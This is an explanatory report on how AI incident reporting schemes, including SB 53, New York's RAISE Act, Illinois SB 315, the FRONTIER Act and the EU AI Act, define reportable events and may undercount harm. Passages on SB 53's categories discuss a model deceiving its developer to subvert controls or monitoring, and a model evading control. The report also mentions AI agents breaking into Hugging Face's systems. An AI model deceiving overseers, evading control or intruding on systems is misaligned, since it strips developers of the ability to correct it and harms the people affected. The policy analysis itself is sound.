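# Scope limits in AI incident reporting and whether they undercount the most serious harms

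## What AI incident reporting is and what limits it

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or came close to doing so. Regulators, developers and researchers use these accounts to find out what goes wrong and stop it happening again. An incident reporting scheme is any standing arrangement for collecting them, whether it is based on a law, a contract or volunteer work. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had such schemes, but people are only starting to build them for AI.

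Every AI incident reporting scheme has scope limits, which are rules that decide whether an event belongs in the scheme before anyone judges how serious it was. A scheme could in principle record every event its rules cover and still miss most of the harm. For example, a scheme limited to deaths could log every death but hold no record of a million people refused credit because of a faulty model. Whether any real scheme misses this much depends on its limits, which anyone can read, and on where the harm occurs, which is much harder to measure.

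### Four kinds of scheme

Where reporting is a legal duty, companies must report incidents to a public authority or risk a penalty. Under the EU AI Act, reports on high-risk AI systems go to national authorities, and reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk go to the EU's AI Office. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law, which requires frontier developers (companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Neither law requires individual reports to be made public, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

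A contract can also require the supplier of a system to tell the customer when something goes wrong. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite White House memoranda from 2024 that required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies. Such a term applies only between the parties to the contract, which do not include bystanders harmed by the system.

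Bodies that receive voluntary incident reports usually offer some protection to those who submit them. The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Aviation workers send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to the 2026 conference version of Wei and Heim's paper, which also describes a railway copy that only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that AI developers in the United States have had a voluntary channel since October 2026, when three federal agencies published guidance on sharing incidents and near misses with them. The agencies were the standards institute NIST, the National Security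 Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

The last kind is a database built from news. A journalist or reader supplies the account, an editor or software receives it, and the company involved need not cooperate or even know. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from the Georgetown think tank CSET, calls this citizen reporting and argues that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each fall short alone. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare, for instance, left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

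### What counts as an incident

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases its definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. A serious incident involves more severe harm of the same four kinds.

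| What suffers | Incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or breach |
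| Property, communities, environment | Harm | Serious harm |

A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

These categories are broader than the table suggests. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. They accept that development can cause harm before release, for example when a company trains a model in breach of copyright. They chose the words "series of events" so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. They left each jurisdiction to decide how much harm is "serious", and the OECD's summary, *Name it to tame it*, presents this flexibility as deliberate.

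The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by editors, defines incidents differently from the OECD. Version 2 of its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. An allegation is enough, and no harm has to occur. If a robot swings dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the database's editors would record an incident, while under the OECD's terms the same event is a hazard.

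The database's definition is narrower in some respects, though. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event, and for near harm they also require that something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, that is usually not near harm, because a built-in safeguard prevented the injury. The OECD's definition of a hazard has no such condition, so counts of "near misses" from the two sources may cover different things.

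### Five tests for an event

An event must pass five tests to enter a scheme's records. Each invented case below is a difficult case for one of those tests.

The whose-system test concerns who built or ran the system and whether that party has to report. If a two-person firm's agent, built on a freely downloadable model, empties a customer's bank account, a law that binds only frontier developers requires no one to report it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think this gap is growing: by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and in June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

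Whether an incident is in scope can also depend on whether the system is in training, testing, internal use or release. If a model still in testing deletes another company's customer records, the harm is the same as if the model had been on sale, but a scheme written for products on the market may not cover it. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, US law was patchy in September 2026, and a company that found alarming behaviour in testing might have no clear duty to disclose it unless the case involved a data breach, affected investors, harmed consumers or fell under a sector's own rule.

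Reporting schemes also differ in the kinds of harm they cover. If a hiring tool rejected every applicant who had taken parental leave, the OECD's definition would count that as an incident, but a scheme modelled on industrial safety would have no category for it because nobody was injured and nothing broke. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine US industries and found that most safety schemes do not take reports of rights violations, perhaps because people rather than machines used to commit them.

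The test of size and cause combines two requirements, because schemes usually cover an event only if the AI system produced a harm of the required size. *A hospital's triage model ranks a stroke patient low, and the patient dies after nine hours in a crowded waiting room.* A death is serious enough for almost any scheme, but people will dispute whether the ranking or the crowding caused it. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" allows for a loose causal link. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and they do not require the system to be the main cause.

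Finally, the counting rule determines whether repeated or spread-out harm is one incident, many or none. If a billing model overcharges two million households by three dollars each, the harm could be counted as a single loss of six million dollars or as two million losses, each too small to meet any threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, with no agreed way to count harm from one model across many people or many deployments. A scheme with a modest threshold can still exclude the overcharge if it measures each household's loss separately.

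### Narrow scope or wide

People who want reporting schemes kept narrow have practical reasons. Someone has to review the reports, often by hand, and Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report adds work for both companies and authorities. Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold drops too low, reports of doubtful value overwhelm the system, and complaints about products can crowd out reports of dangers. Reporting duties also accumulate, as in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements. Some of these are duplicates, and the fragmentation makes the data harder to combine.

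A penalty also needs a clear rule about what must be reported. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which defect documents it wanted, carmakers denied that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the issues the regulator had identified. Broader reporting duties can even shrink the record, because companies that expect their reports to be used against them in court may write less down. Hoefer observes that a frank account of what failed, and of when the engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher.

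The argument for wide scope is that severe events are rare, so a scheme limited to deaths provides few cases to learn from, and provides them late. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, therefore recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

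Sidhu and colleagues relay the argument that "systemic" harms look insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate. No single report of such a harm would cross a high reporting threshold. Information about harm can also be scattered. In the United States, information about pesticide injuries comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, and Wei and Heim expect AI to be at least as complicated. They add that models can develop unexpected abilities after release and cause types of incident that nobody anticipated. A law with a closed list of reportable incidents could miss these.

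The disagreement over scope depends largely on whether small AI events predict large ones. In several older industries, they do so well enough that reducing near misses has reduced accidents. It is still a guess that this holds for AI, and Wei and Heim make their case conditional on AI incidents following similar proportions. Specifying the kind of scheme resolves some of the disagreement, since a narrow legal duty can exist alongside a broad voluntary exchange, but the 23 railroads are a reason not to rely too heavily on that answer.

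### Exclusion and underreporting

An event can be missing from a scheme's records because the rules excluded it or because nobody reported it, and the data don't show which. Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to distinguish these cases, using a funnel of six filters that an event must pass to appear in a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and make a record that survives. That record must reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick the report up. Losses at these first five filters are underreporting in a broad sense. The sixth filter is scope, where the database's rules exclude events. Losses compound across the filters. If each of the first five let through 80% of events, only about a third would reach the sixth.

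Underreporting has several known causes. Automated monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Fear of liability also discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded reports from legal discovery, according to Wei and Heim. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, acknowledges that databases built from news miss what the press does not cover and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

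An incident reporting scheme can receive reports of most events its rules admit and still miss most harmful events. One study put the reporting rate for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft at 91%, a figure that Wei and Heim quote as evidence of good coverage. If a hypothetical AI scheme had the same rate, and its rules admitted 100 of the 1,000 harmful events that AI systems caused in a year, it would receive 91 reports. That is 9.1% of the events, and perfect reporting would add only nine more. The share of total harm in its records could vary widely, depending on how severe the admitted and excluded events were. The records would cover 77% of the harm if each admitted event did 50 units of harm and each excluded event did one, but only 0.2% if those amounts were reversed.

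Penalties, legal protection and better monitoring can raise the reporting rate for events the rules cover, but only changing the rules can make excluded events reportable. GovAI notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Stricter enforcement of that threshold would therefore not have produced a report.

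In practice the border between the two is less clear, because the company that must report often decides whether an event is in scope. Several US states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Companies then did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key, which made the encryption useless. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole.

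## Deciding whether an event is reportable under US frontier AI laws

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term the same way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

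SB 53 requires a report only if the company is a frontier developer, the event involved one of its frontier models, and the event fits one of four categories. The amount of harm matters only in deciding whether the event fits a category.

### Who has to report

AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the act's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a frontier model. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A frontier model must also be a foundation model, meaning one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A model that only analyzes chest X-rays would be outside the law, whatever its size.

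Most companies that use AI or build products on it are therefore outside the law too. A bank that runs its fraud checks on a frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. A firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model isn't one either, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, computing power above the threshold. Frontier developers don't have to report incidents involving their own smaller models, although the act encourages them to.

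A developer's duty to report does not depend on its revenue, but the penalty does. Only a "large" frontier developer, whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, can face the act's civil penalty for failing to report. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model above the threshold must also report, but it cannot face this penalty.

The duty to report doesn't depend on whether the model has been released. None of the four categories refers to the public or the market, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model still in training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model halfway through its training run is not yet a frontier model.

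### The four categories

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from that risk, which the act defines by mass casualties or very large property losses |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

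Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model and sold them abroad, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft led to someone's injury or death, though one minor injury would be enough. The same threshold applies when a developer loses control of a model. Property damage alone does not qualify in either case.

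The act uses a wider version of the weights category only in its whistleblower chapter, where damage to property is enough and the model can be any foundation model. That version helps determine which employees the act protects, but it doesn't affect what the company must report.

The deception category is the only one under which a developer might have to report before anyone comes to harm. It has five conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

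- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques.
- It uses them against its own developer. Deceiving a customer is not enough.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The manner in which it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Lawyers have found several of these conditions hard to apply. The act does not define "deceptive techniques", and Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that deception is especially hard to establish if it depends on what an AI agent intended or tried to hide. A model that openly breaks a rule may only be using every available means to finish its task. The exception for evaluations is narrower than it looks, since a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to elicit deception.

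Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. An incident with small losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. They also object that a developer may need to investigate before it knows whether its model deceived it or has become more dangerous, yet the law makes the answer a condition for reporting. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the mandatory threshold. It involved no deaths or injuries, so it could hardly have qualified under any other category.

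### What makes a risk catastrophic

Two of the four categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A regulator cannot combine the two measures, so 40 serious injuries and $900 million in damage would not meet either threshold. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

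The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes theft by false pretences.
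- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The act then excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model provides but that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity by the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

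The act does not define "single incident", and because the phrase follows the words about property, there is some doubt about whether it applies to deaths or only to financial losses. The narrower reading is hard to sustain. The list of conduct is attached to the same phrase, so if the phrase did not apply to deaths, 51 deaths would count whatever the model had done.

A second uncertainty is how much harm must occur. SB 53 covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena read as requiring harm at the full threshold. On their reading, if a model carried out a cyberattack that could easily have cost $2 billion but engineers stopped it at $200 million, the event would not fall into this category. One could argue that the risk still materialised and did harm, but their reading is more natural, because a risk of losing over $1 billion has not materialised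 when the loss is a fifth of that.

The list of conduct alone excludes a lot of harm. Suppose a frontier model miscalculates drug doses and 60 hospital patients die. The model did not help with a weapon or attack a computer. If a human had made the same mistake, the charge might be negligent killing, which is neither murder nor assault. The developer would have to report the deaths only if the error counted as a "loss of control", another term the act does not define. A regulator could interpret the term broadly, but a developer could reasonably reply that it controlled the model throughout and the model made a mistake.

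### A loss of $1.2 billion

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a faulty update to its model. The updated model corrupts the accounts of firms that use it for bookkeeping, and 4,000 of them lose $300,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total, before the developer withdraws the update. Assume all of this counts as loss of property, nobody is hurt and the model deceived no one. The only category of reportable incident that could still apply is harm from a catastrophic risk.

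Under the single-incident rule, the result depends on what counts as the incident. If the update was the incident, the $1.2 billion loss exceeds the threshold. If each firm's failure was a separate incident, there were 4,000 incidents, and each reached 0.03% of the threshold. If the developer had sent the update to 2,000 firms on Monday and the rest on Thursday, someone could also count two incidents of $600 million, neither of which would reach the threshold. SB 53 has no rule, such as a common-cause test or a time limit, for choosing between these counts. One can argue for a single incident because one decision by one company caused every loss, or for many because the model did the damage in different accounts and at different times.

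The case is easier under the listed-conduct rule. The developer has nothing to report, even if everyone agrees that this was one incident. The model did not help with a weapon, and corrupting records by mistake is not theft, extortion, or a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. The model also remained under its developer's control, since withdrawing the update stopped the damage.

The counting rule would determine whether the event is reportable if the updated model, unsupervised, sent false invoices and took $300,000 from each firm. A human who did this would be committing theft by false pretences, so the conduct would now be on the list.

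| | Counted as one incident of $1.2 billion | Counted as 4,000 incidents of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update corrupts accounts | Not reportable: conduct not listed | Not reportable: conduct not listed and each loss too small |
| Unsupervised model takes the money | Reportable | Not reportable: each loss too small |

Only one of the four combinations leads to a report, although the firms lose the same amount in each.

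### Deadlines, channels and publication in California

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report is short and must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Developers may amend it later. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a form like this would give investigators the facts they need, such as how the developer detected the problem and how long it took to stop it.

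A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same mechanism. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. An outsider also has to explain why the event qualifies. That is feasible for an injury but much harder for deception, because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs.

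Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could alert the state to a danger that has not yet become an incident, but they depend on the developer's own assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty applies only to risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, companies have an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all.

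The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, though a total of zero would not by itself show that the year was safe. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

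The act also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by the same date, to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not have to cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", so it could change who has to report without changing what they have to report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes practical choices that officials still have to make, including how to triage information about incidents and how to ensure that the government receives enough of it.

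### New York's change of definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition. In an early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate as S. 6953-A, a "safety incident" was one of four kinds of warning sign:

- A frontier model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested.
- Someone stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped or got out by accident.
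- Technical or administrative controls failed critically.
- Someone used the model without authorisation.

The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but no harm had to occur. Lawmakers later made known cases of critical harm reportable too, and kept the warning signs. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025, and it appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

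The original version of New York's RAISE Act never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the governor approved the act on the condition that amendments bring it closer to California's. The governor signed these amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the original article and substituted California's four categories.

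| | As signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Any frontier developer |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Size of mass harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
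| Single incident | Not required | Required |
| Model's unsupervised conduct | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment widened the act in some ways by removing the spending threshold, roughly halving the number of casualties needed for mass harm, and adding evasion of control to the conduct that counts. But it removed most of the requirements to report incidents before they cause harm. Under the original text, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have had to report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrated a greater risk of critical harm, whereas the amended text does not require a report unless someone is hurt.

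The original text would also have treated the 4,000 firms differently. Their $1.2 billion loss would have met the size test because the harm did not have to come from a single incident. The developer could still have argued that the loss was not critical harm because a faulty update was not a crime of recklessness or gross negligence. It would then have had to consider whether the update was a critical failure of its controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text settles the matter in the developer's favour.

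### Deadlines in New York and Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's, including the single-incident and listed-conduct requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model for state frontier AI laws. Shared definitions simplify compliance, but an event excluded in California will also be excluded in the other two states.

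| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
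| First annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

All three states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, a channel for the public and regular summaries of risk from internal use. Their other deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a company still working out whether its model practised deception could say that it has not discovered one yet. Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test, but a definite finding by the developer also starts the deadline. The reasonable-belief test partly answers Arnold and Llerena's complaint because it requires less investigation than proof, but the developer must still believe that every condition is met.

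New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there. The new office can also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, including information about what happened after an incident. In Illinois, the annual report must include any recommended changes to the act, not only changes to particular definitions.

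### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would remove the injury conditions that the three states share. It was introduced in the House in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

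The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same four categories, but it would require reports of unauthorised access to weights and loss of control whether or not anyone was hurt. This is close to the minimum that Arnold and Llerena recommend. They argue that a law limited to mass casualties and massive damage would give the government little information it would not get anyway, and that a short form is a light enough burden to justify a wider scope. Read literally, however, the wider wording would require a federal report when an engineer opened a file of model weights without permission, and Wei and Heim's warning about reports of doubtful value would apply. The Act still does not define "loss of control", which matters more when no injury is needed to confirm that something went wrong.

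Developers would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had occurred, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public could report confidentially through the same channel. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and would apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

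The bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the thresholds of more than 50 people killed or injured and more than $1 billion in property damage. It adds help with cyber weapons to the listed conduct. Its commas also make clear that "arising from a single incident" applies to deaths and injuries as well as property. The corrupted accounts of the 4,000 firms would still not be reportable unless an official treated the faulty update as a loss of control.

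The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in frontier incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards in an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue over violations, but their states could not add a category of incident that Congress had left out.

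## Deciding whether an event is reportable under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by the harm they cause. Unlike the US state laws, it sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar loss, so one death can be enough. It also has no list of qualifying conduct and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The Act is limited mainly by which systems it covers and when its duties start. In December 2026, the duty to report clearly applies to developers of the most capable models, but it probably applies to almost no one who sells AI systems for hiring, lending or medicine.

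### One route for systems and one for models

Article 73 covers AI systems, meaning finished tools such as a program that sorts job applications. The current text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 73*, requires the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it occurred. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law covers, or a safety component of one, such as software that stops a lift from falling. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use. The listed uses include hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety in critical infrastructure.

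Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable of the models on which companies build other products. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The experts who led the drafting of the relevant code of practice assumed that these duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

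One event can require a report on each route. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on another company's frontier model and the tool rejects women, the recruitment company may have to report as the system's provider and the developer as the model's provider. If one company made both the system and the model, both reports go to the AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, introduced that rule and took effect on 27 July 2026. The rule has exceptions for products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the courts and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office also receives reports about high-risk systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

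### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
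- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, but the Act has no equivalent of the OECD's "hazard" category, so it does not cover near misses.

The Act leaves most of these terms open, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold for "serious" as hard to apply uniformly. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The readings that follow come from that draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025). It covers only high-risk systems, it is not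 law, and several of its lists still end in a bracketed ellipsis.

A death needs no further test of severity. Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent loss of a bodily function, a new or prolonged hospital stay, and surgery to prevent such harm. It also includes psychological illness that prevents someone from functioning day to day. The Commission adapted the list from its guidance on medical devices. An extra night in hospital because software misread a patient's scan would count as serious harm.

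Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible as well as serious, which excludes most outages. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption are contaminated water, essential records that nobody can restore, and a power substation that takes years to replace. If an AI system blacked out a city for three days, the disruption would not count as irreversible, although any deaths it caused would still count as harm to health.

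The rights category is the only one without the word "serious", so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection by a hiring tool would be reportable. But the European Commission limits the category to infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes people by gender or ethnicity and a credit score that excludes certain neighbourhoods. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.

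The Commission can support its narrower reading by pointing out that the defined term is "serious incident", but lawmakers wrote "serious" into the other categories and left it out of this one. The narrower reading also makes it hard to count the people affected, because the draft has no number for "large scale" and no rule for adding up the people one tool rejects at a hundred employers. Critics say the draft assumes one system and one event.

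Under the draft, harm to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The cost of repair or loss of value is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A €600 fault in a €10,000 machine would pass that minimum, while €4 million of damage to a €100 million factory would not. This is hard to reconcile with a footnote in the draft that requires any assessment of seriousness to consider the monetary value of the harm. The draft also lists permanence, cultural value, knock-on effects and the effect on people's livelihoods as factors. It does not settle whether a purely financial loss is harm to property. Perset and Aranda include financial loss in harm to property in the OECD's terms, and the Commission aims to align with the OECD where possible.

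The Commission borrows its criteria for environmental harm from EU environmental law. They are the condition of the place before the damage and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

### From malfunction to harm

A serious incident must start with "an incident or malfunctioning", but the Act defines neither word. The draft guidance defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's technical documentation specifies, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour can all qualify.

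The Commission's examples suggest that harm from a system working exactly as designed can be reportable, although those definitions might exclude it. One example is a system that decides whose electricity to cut in a shortage and keeps cutting off poor areas because it uses a proxy for household income. Another is a loan model that uses postcodes and rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Both systems could do this without deviating from their design. The wider reading makes more sense, because otherwise a provider could avoid reporting discrimination by documenting it as intended behaviour.

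The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Under the European Commission's "but for" test, the incident is a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred in the form it took without the incident. A human decision between the incident and the harm does not break the link. If software misreads a scan and a patient is harmed because a doctor relied on the result, the software caused the harm indirectly.

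This test helps with the case of the stroke patient who died in a crowded waiting room after a triage model ranked them low. The ranking was a cause if a correct one would probably have saved the patient, even if a shorter queue would have too. The provider doesn't have to find that its system was the main cause.

Under the draft, the causal link should count only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and not if the incident was due to users' "unexpected errors". Article 3(49) contains no such restriction. A provider that wants to avoid a report could therefore argue that users made unexpected errors, and the provider makes the first assessment itself.

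### Deadlines

Article 73 sets reporting deadlines. Article 55 gives no fixed number of days, so the deadlines for general-purpose models come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), one chapter of a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

| What happened | High-risk system, Article 73 | General-purpose model, Code of Practice |
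|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No such category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, because Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established the link. A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The Commission's draft treats it as reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so the category shortens the deadline without adding to the events that must be reported.

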